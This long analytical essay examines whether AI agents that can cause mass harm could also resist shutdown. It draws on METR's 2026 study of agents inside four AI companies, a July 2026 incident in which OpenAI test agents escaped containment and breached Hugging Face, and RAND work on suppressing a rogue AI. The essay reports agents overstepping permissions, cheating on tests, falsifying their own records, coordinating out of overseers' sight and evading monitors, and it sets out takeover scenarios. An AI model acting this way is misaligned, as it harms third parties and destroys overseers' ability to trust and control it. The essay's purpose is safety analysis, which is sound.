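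These results are still worrying, because a model that disobeys a clear instruction in 7% of runs would do so many times a day if millions of people used it. Some of those models might one day succeed in resisting shutdown.

### METR's study inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most direct test so far of whether AI systems could keep running when people want to stop them. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

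METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment and how much opposition it could withstand. METR sorted the evidence under three terms borrowed from criminal investigations. *Means* are the harmful actions agents can take. *Motive* is whether they might attempt such actions. *Opportunity* is whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards. Motive corresponds to willingness to resist shutdown, while the ability to resist depends on both means and opportunity. An agent with modest skills in a careless company may therefore be harder to stop than a very skilled one in a careful company, so it is worth studying companies as well as models.

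**Means.** METR tested agents on four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. When agents could easily check their progress, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and predicting what an opponent would do.

In a small test of concealment, a METR researcher wrote 16 strategies that would evade Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and asked models to tell them apart. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than guessing. Thirty-two strategies are too few to distinguish a model that guesses from one that is right 60% of the time, but a model with reliable judgement would have done far better. Inventing a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one.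 Agents that attempted sabotage also gave nonsensical justifications, and some of their efforts to hide the sabotage drew attention to it.

**Motive.** Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular AI model, but the account for it had no credit left, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

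80,000 Hours considers this sort of behaviour the most likely reason for a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Agents usually have limited computing power for a task, and taking more would help them finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The motive METR found is a weak reason to fight a long shutdown effort, because an agent that takes extra computers to finish a task has little reason to defend them once the task is done.

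**Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, and was able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thinks this would be very hard for current models. Rein could plan in private, whereas the most advanced models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems. If the monitors could have read his notes, they would have caught him almost immediately.

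Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile agent within days, or weeks at most. He did not expect the monitoring to catch every harmful act, but the agent would need many such acts to achieve anything important. After catching it, staff could find and undo most of what it had done.

### What METR concluded

On this evidence, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or defended it against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours overstates the finding when it says that models "now have" all three, because it leaves out "plausibly".

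The foothold that Rein thought an agent could gain unnoticed at Anthropic may be very small. It would be enough to run about one copy of a frontier model, while Karnofsky's scenario of AI systems defeating humanity assumes hundreds of millions.

To survive an investigation, an agent would have to understand who was watching, keep its access, maintain spare copies, and avoid leaving records that contradicted each other. Investigators can compare the agent's written reasoning with bills, network logs and lists of the commands it ran, and a single contradiction might be enough to expose it. In AISI's simulated networks, by contrast, an agent can fail dozens of times and still win.

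80,000 Hours connects this with how companies train models. Agents do best when they can make many small attempts, see at once whether each has worked, and gradually improve. METR calls this hill-climbing. Breaking into a computer often allows it, but an agent hiding from an investigator may not learn that it has made a mistake until someone shuts it down.

METR concluded that a *large* deployment could not hide from an active investigation, but it didn't rule out that a very small one might. This possibility would matter a great deal if one copy, left alone for a week, could do enough harm by itself, but it hardly matters for a catastrophe that needs enormous computing power.

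### Damage and survival in the same months

AISI's results for Mythos Preview appeared only weeks after METR's study, and the two may have tested much the same model. METR does not say whether it examined Mythos Preview, but it had access to Anthropic's most capable internal models until mid-March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the company first had Mythos-class models in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints his statement.

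If the test results are accurate, models of one generation could take over a simulated company network on their own but could barely tell a good plan for hiding from a bad one. A model can apparently be much better at hacking than at evasion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both follow from a single general competence.

A defender of the claim can reply, with good reason, that the comparison is unfair. AISI measured damage with nobody resisting, while METR measured survival against the staff of a leading AI company, so it is unsurprising that the models did better in AISI's tests. If AISI had put alert defenders on its networks, the same poor judgement and clumsy concealment might have ruined the attacks. On this view, real destructive capability requires stealth, so a model without stealth can neither cause a catastrophe nor resist shutdown.

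The reply is strong for attacks on well-defended targets, but many targets are badly defended. The Knight Capital failure lasted 45 minutes without anyone being deceived, and WannaCry locked computers in hospitals across England without hiding. An agent can also succeed without stealth by acting quickly. If it needed the same 20 hours as a human expert to take over a network, it would finish well within the days or weeks that Rein thought it might take Anthropic to notice a hostile agent. His estimate may be too long for this case, since an openly destructive attack is easier to notice than quiet misconduct. But the victims would notice it first, and somebody would have to work out which company's agent was responsible before anyone could switch it off.

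The tests therefore provide good evidence for only one of the two things a counterexample requires. Agents of early 2026 very probably could not have resisted a determined shutdown by their developers. It is much less certain that they could have caused mass harm, because that has to be inferred from attacks on small, undefended networks.

### How far to trust the study

METR calls its study a pilot and acknowledges its weaknesses. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information. Four companies took part, and the public wouldn't know if a fifth had left because its results were embarrassing. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR announced such removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

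METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These pressures would tend to make the companies' safeguards look better than they were, which could have led METR to underestimate how well a rogue deployment would survive. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, although they did have that right in some of METR's earlier work.

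Rein tested monitoring from the inside for three weeks at only one of the four companies, Anthropic. METR had other information about monitoring at Google, Meta and OpenAI, but nobody tested it in the same way. Anthropic's monitoring could be better or worse than theirs.

An agent that is good at concealment might also conceal that skill. According to the treacherous turn argument, a competent schemer would deliberately fail METR's concealment test. METR's access to the raw chains of thought makes this less likely, because a model that has to reason in writing would need either to plan its failure in text that METR could read or to fail convincingly without planning. This protection could disappear if future models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

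### After March 2026

METR forecast that the robustness of plausible rogue deployments would increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. Its later publications on related subjects are narrower.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without people noticing. The assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls only Model 2. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may be better at this than it believes, that such abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. "Unlikely" is also a weaker claim than METR's spring conclusion that agents did not have the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, though the two statements address different questions and the difference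 in wording may mean little.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. thezvi briefly summarizes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it includes no new tests of what agents can do.

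*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Its evidence comes from METR's tests of publicly available models, whereas the spring study had access to unreleased ones. Better research skills don't necessarily make agents better at hiding, but such fast progress makes the agents METR studied in March a poor guide to the agents of a year later.

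In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI's test can no longer measure the model's limit.

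Suppose, for illustration, that surviving a company's all-out shutdown effort is as hard as a cyber task four times as long as the attack needed for mass harm. That gap is two doublings of task length. At 8 months per doubling, models would be able to cause mass harm 16 months before they could survive the shutdown effort. At 4.7 months per doubling, the gap would be just over nine months. Either gap would refute the prediction that the ability to resist shutdown arrives no later than destructive capability, at least against this level of opposition. But nine months would give a company or government little time to learn from a first disaster.

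The true gap could be much longer, because hill-climbing is a poor way to teach skills like hiding. It could also be shorter. Companies have strong commercial reasons to want agents that are good at long-term strategy, though 80,000 Hours says nobody yet knows whether scaling up current methods will be enough to produce them. An agent that learned to plan a product launch over several months might also be better at planning how to evade an investigation.

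### Agents that run on someone else's computers

METR's finding concerns agents inside the companies that made them, which have great advantages over a rogue agent. The companies own or directly rent the machines, keep the records, issue the passwords, and can halt everything at once if they accept the consequences. An investigator who finds a suspicious program can usually stop it within a minute.

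If the agent runs outside Anthropic, its pursuers first have to find it. They may then need help from a cloud provider unaware of the problem, or a court order in another country. The Conficker Working Group faced a similar problem when it had to get domains blocked in more than 100 countries. An agent that could not survive a day of serious searching inside Anthropic might last much longer on scattered machines, even if it were no more capable.

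But if the agent left the company, it would also lose the computing power and permissions of the employee it works for. It would have to find replacements for both, and it would need its weights. 80,000 Hours reports that at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek as of May 2026. This barrier doesn't exist for a model whose developer has published the weights, and a person who downloads the model can also supply the computers. METR considered AI systems that spread outside their developers' control in a separate analysis in 2024.

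Anthropic seems less confident in its defences when customers use a model than when its own staff do. Its August report rates catastrophic harm from known kinds of misbehaviour as "likely to be mitigated" in internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in customer use. Anthropic also considers such harm less likely to arise with customers in the first place, so the weaker rating doesn't mean it thinks the overall risk is higher there.

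An agent can also harm outsiders without leaving its developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer can switch off such an agent as easily as METR's finding suggests, but only after someone tells the developer that the attack is coming from its own computers.

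## The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack that nobody had authorised. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders, Hugging Face had staff who fought back, so the attack gives some evidence on whether agents that can break into a company can also keep running when people want to stop them.

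### From a message board to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in an environment that should have kept them from reaching the internet or one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

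Some of the tasks were impossible, and according to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board there, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed.

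The agents also reached the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and at 16:07 UTC one of them ran its own command there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters. About 700 agents took part.

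Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The actions run from 9 July to 13 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). The company says the agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside its systems (reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*).

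They took full control of at least one server and copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concludes that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to the company or its customers. The damage was far below the scale of California's legal threshold.

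The agents' access would have allowed them to do more damage. One found a key that could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It did neither because, according to its written reasoning, this would pose huge ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials for other purposes. The modest damage therefore partly reflects what the agents were trying to do, and doesn't show how much harm they could have done.

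### An attack for information nobody needed

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had gone to Hugging Face's servers hoping to learn how they would be scored. Hugging Face believed that they had come to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

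Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for about 60. Many were also looking for solutions. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of them attacked a real company for information that would not have helped them.

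The agents were close to what titotal means by a flawed system. They could hack well enough to defeat a company's production security, but they misunderstood the test they were taking and did not discover their mistake during days of work. They were brittle, although their mistake was about a test score and not about their chances of surviving a conflict with humans.

### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had said nothing about many of them nearing the end of their budgets (the computing each run was allowed). OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so its staff are unlikely to have stopped the agents in response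 to it. As with WannaCry, luck may have done much to limit the attack.

The remaining agents continued to collect credentials and copied Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July and cut off the agents' access that day. It revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Its staff first tried to reconstruct what had happened with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked them because the requests contained real attack commands. They then used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

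Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI then realised that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

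### Did anyone try to stop them?

OpenAI could have intervened before the attack began. On 27 June, its monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before and kept it until 4 July, when their heavy use crashed the service. The fact that they kept running that week is not evidence for or against their ability to resist shutdown, because people could have stopped them and decided not to.

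Agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI took about 276 hours to notice that something was wrong, and nobody there was trying to stop the agents during those 11 days. OpenAI then took another 5.6 hours to begin stopping the runs, so *D* made up 98% of *D* + *S* in the response-time condition. The comparison is rough because the agents that set off the alarm on 19 July were not the ones that had attacked Hugging Face.

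The agents did little to bring about this long period of freedom. Wijk and colleagues found that they often reasoned about automated security checks that stood in their way but rarely considered how to avoid detection by people. They wrote tens of thousands of messages on a service that OpenAI owned. An agent can stay on simply because nobody is looking for it, so staying on doesn't show that it could survive a search.

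Hugging Face did search, and it locked the agents out of its own systems. The agents reacted mildly to losing access. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked and that this method of attack was no longer usable. But Hugging Face could not switch the agents off, and for another week OpenAI did not know that it needed to.

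The agents of 19 July provide a better test. They had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's server clusters and obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They were in as good a position as any agents in the summer of 2026 to interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's detailed list of events includes no attempt by them to do so.

| Episode | What the agents gained | Time until people acted | What ended it | Efforts to survive |
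|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software service, from 26 June | Administrator control | 9 days | The service crashed and OpenAI took it offline | Created lasting administrator accounts |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Control of several clusters; private data and code | About 2 days | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest | No known resistance to the lockout |
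| OpenAI's server cluster, 19 July | Administrator control; 956 secrets | 5.6 hours after the alert | OpenAI stopped the runs | Created an administrator account; no known interference with the shutdown |

The administrator accounts are the closest thing to preparation for a struggle, since they could have preserved the agents' access to a service after someone changed a password. But they would not have kept an agent running once OpenAI ended its run.

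Completing the shutdown took much longer than starting it. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the software service that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version from that family and shut it down too. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding, but a company that needs ten days to find every running version of a model might need much longer if the model were hiding.

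### Agents that gave up their own runs

Agents on the message board often ran experiments that could end their own runs. Some tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether a modified, easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Others risked crashing the computer environment they worked in. One agent ran such an experiment after another agent urged it to, and its record ends soon afterwards. The group then warned everyone not to repeat it.

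A coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They sometimes applied pressure, telling one reluctant agent that it had already spoiled its chance of passing but that its experiment could save hundreds of others. That agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but apparently decided to go ahead. Another agent gave up a very large remaining budget after similar persuasion.

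These agents used their remaining time to try to pass the test or to help others pass it. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument about self-protection, since an agent that thinks it has already failed at its goal has much less reason to protect itself. Some agents did protect themselves while they still had a chance of passing. One designed a way to gather information about the scorer, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because the experiment might have made the agent fail.

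This behaviour matters to the claim about shutdown because an attack can succeed even if many of the agents that contribute to it do not survive. The investigators describe these sacrifices mainly in the work on tricking the scorer, not in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the sacrifices are indirect evidence about how agents would behave in a destructive attack. They do suggest that agents can cooperate on a harmful project without each one resisting shutdown.

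### What outlasted the agents

A defender of the claim can reply that the group of agents is the relevant unit, because people needed to shut down the whole group, and it was much more durable than any of its members. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget, and the successor directed hundreds of others. By the time an agent's run ended, its discoveries were already on the board.

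The events of early July give this reply some support. OpenAI replaced the compromised software service on 6 July, which erased the first message board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon, new agents had reached the internet and set up another board. OpenAI notes that their model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in ways nobody intended. The habit was therefore probably in the model itself, which cleaning the servers would not change.

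Information also survived. The agents that broke into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July included some that ran on a different research model and had no part in the Hugging Face attack. They found a stored key and other materials left by earlier agents, and used them to regain administrator control.

This makes such agents harder to stop, but it is different from resisting shutdown. Each time, the activity resumed because OpenAI launched new agents. If OpenAI had kept the model off after 5 July, the model's habits and the leftover files could not have done anything on their own. The danger is that people will mistakenly believe they have fixed a problem and turn the system back on. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights.

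### Altered records

Agents also learned to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), where the record showed a different command from the one the computer had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. Many agents also wanted to erase evidence of earlier cheating, but they found no case of an agent changing a past entry in the real record.

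Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they cited the automated scorer, never human investigators. But people also read those records, and anyone searching for a rogue deployment would compare them with other evidence. Agents that can alter some of the records make that comparison harder, whatever their reason.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. But Wijk and colleagues found altered commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs, in which case OpenAI had a more reliable record than the one it gave the outside investigators.

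### How much the investigators could see

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The three outside investigators spent six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the transcripts, and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators took no payment and believe they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

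Their study period ended on 13 July, six days before agents took over OpenAI's cluster. No outside group has published a comparable study of the six days in between. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel as writing that the public evidence is "totally consistent" with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. This is true, but it is true of any company at any time, because an undiscovered deployment would leave no public evidence. OpenAI has rebuilt the compromised cluster and replaced the machines it knew agents had controlled, which would have removed at least a careless deployment.

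The agents were also working without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers get. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring about agents inside AI companies, which will continue to test new models with their safeguards off.

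All three episodes in the table happened at OpenAI within a month, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a single model. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the behavior may not be unique to OpenAI. But three episodes this closely related are too few to estimate how often agents would attack or accept being switched off.

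### How far towards a takeover?

In early 2026, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or looked at hidden answers. In late August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the Hugging Face attack was more than half of the way from such cases to a full AI takeover, by a route that begins with taking over an AI company. She was describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover.

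Cotra expects another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to start one within six months. In her scenario, the deployment would weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer and more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of the company. Governments might by then depend on AI too, which would allow the agents to seize power.

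She grants that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide, but she worries that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. She is therefore unsure that another warning shot this clear will come before it is too late.

In Cotra's scenario, the agents disable the systems that could remove them long before they do anything catastrophic. This fits the view that a takeover requires the ability to resist shutdown, but it gives no reason to think that smaller catastrophes do. The scenario also requires agents to stay hidden from people who are looking for them. The July agents showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves and break into well-defended systems, but they never tried to hide in this way. Cotra argues that they could have hidden if they had wanted to. She may be right, but in METR's spring tests, agents were poor at judging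 which plans would escape notice. The July agents' judgement doesn't seem much better, since they spent a long time mistakenly fearing a scorer.

Others considered the attack less novel. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was unusual for its speed and autonomy, but that its methods were familiar and called for familiar defences. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* also says that little about the attack was new, and examines why it attracted so much attention. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray.

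These cautious readings are compatible with much of Cotra's, since an attack that uses ordinary methods can still be alarming because of who carried it out. The limited damage is the best support for the cautious readings, as the attack physically harmed nobody and did not cripple Hugging Face. Cotra's reading is strongest on coordination, because 1,200 agents together did something that people had not planned for and did not understand for nearly two weeks. Neither reading depends on the agents having resisted shutdown.

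### OpenAI's changes to containment

In August, OpenAI announced that it is adding independent layers of isolation around high-risk tests and removing their access to the internet. It is also extending its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had mainly covered coding agents, to training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company would then have noticed the problem within about two days of the agents reaching the internet, instead of 11 days.

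OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have changed the decision of 27 June, when responders knew about the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

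These are targets, and meeting them depends on the monitor recognising a problem. They would mostly shorten *D*. To shorten *S*, OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. It was still developing the tool in August, which suggests that its responders in July had no quick way to stop every affected test at once.

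## Studies of how humans would suppress a rogue AI

The tool OpenAI is building can halt only tests on machines the company controls. If a rogue AI had spread to computers around the world, people would need other ways to stop it. Nobody has had to do this yet, so researchers have studied hypothetical cases.

### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, has since written *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He looked for measures the United States could use against a rogue AI worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help. He examined electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

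Vermeer examines how well a government could do against an AI that he assumes is spreading around the world, poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and might be able to run without human maintainers. Because he assumes from the outset that the AI has a good deal of ability both to cause a catastrophe and to resist shutdown, we can't learn from his paper whether an AI with the first ability would also have the second.

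A nuclear weapon exploded high above the earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At its full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which might destroy the small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulse would cause without setting off such a weapon.

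Each weapon also covers a fairly small area. One explosion would produce a field above 75% of full strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long the intervals would be. An AI with copies in several regions might therefore get some warning.

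The pulses could also wreck the power grid. That might hurt the AI, but people would need electricity and communications to fight whatever was left of it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. If people knew which buildings the AI was using, they could cut off the power there instead.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. One method is to disrupt routing, the system networks use to exchange information about how to reach an address. If the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control most of these networks at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

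The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is easier for the United States to reach. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many lookups working for a while, though most would probably fail after a day. However, a program can use numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might barely affect the AI and could easily do more harm to people.

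Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to get around. Vermeer thinks people could probably disrupt most traffic by disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables, and many satellite and private links. He considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help.

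None of these methods removes the AI from the machines it is on, and people would have to hunt for every copy without the internet. Losing the internet would also disrupt banks, emergency services and power companies. If the AI's plan required thousands of copies to work together, cutting them off from one another might still prevent the catastrophe, but it would do much less against a copy that already controlled a chemical plant.

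Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind, which his colleague Edward Geist named "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks the hunter might win because people could run it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But if people restrict the hunter tightly enough to keep control of it, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and if they don't, it may go rogue too.

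Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution, which makes prevention even more important. This is weak evidence that a rogue AI could survive a worldwide effort to shut it down, because he examined one country acting alone at short notice and left out the measures that people would probably try first. A large AI model needs powerful hardware, so governments that worked together could search the places that have it, which is a much smaller job than disabling the world's electronics. Vermeer expects that planning with other countries before a crisis would make better options available. His paper better supports the claim that brute force is a poor substitute for knowing where the AI is.

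### Not knowing who is attacking

People have to know that a rogue AI exists before they can search for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants did not know this at the start. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, each time with 11 to 14 people playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official.

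The exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

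During the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so guessing wrong could be worse than waiting. If a rogue AI was responsible, a government that mobilised against China would antagonise the country whose help it most needed while the agents kept spreading.

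Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. Participants could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down, or how much harm doing so would cause.

After the second turn, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications that any joint response would rely on. Others argued about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since the civilians might also destroy equipment the government needed.

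This pessimism is weak evidence about what a rogue AI could do, because RAND decided in advance how far the agents had spread. RAND also wrote the week of uncertainty into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take or how much it would delay a decision. The exercise is better evidence about how people would respond. Even experienced officials had no response that suited every suspect, and they wanted quicker attribution before committing themselves. The week's delay is realistic enough, since OpenAI took about a week after Hugging Face discovered the July attack to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

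In the response-time condition, time spent on attribution counts toward *S*, because people have noticed the harm but cannot yet stop its source. Attribution doesn't always delay the response. Hugging Face, for example, locked the agents out of its systems without knowing whose they were. Attribution matters most when agents can move on to other victims, as they do in RAND's scenario.

### Survival before catastrophe

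Agents might also survive for a long time without attacking anyone on this scale. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered agents that escape human control, copy themselves and acquire more computing power. They concluded that it might be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden clusters of computers if the agents running them had expert-level security skills. The three disagreed about whether such agents would ever reach a dangerous scale.

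These conclusions suggest that AI agents would be able to resist shutdown before they could cause a catastrophe, the reverse of the order that critics of the claim expect. A few agents might survive on hidden machines for years while remaining far too weak to cause mass harm, and they might develop destructive capability later or not at all. This would support the prediction about which ability arrives first, but not the broader claim that every destructive system can resist shutdown.

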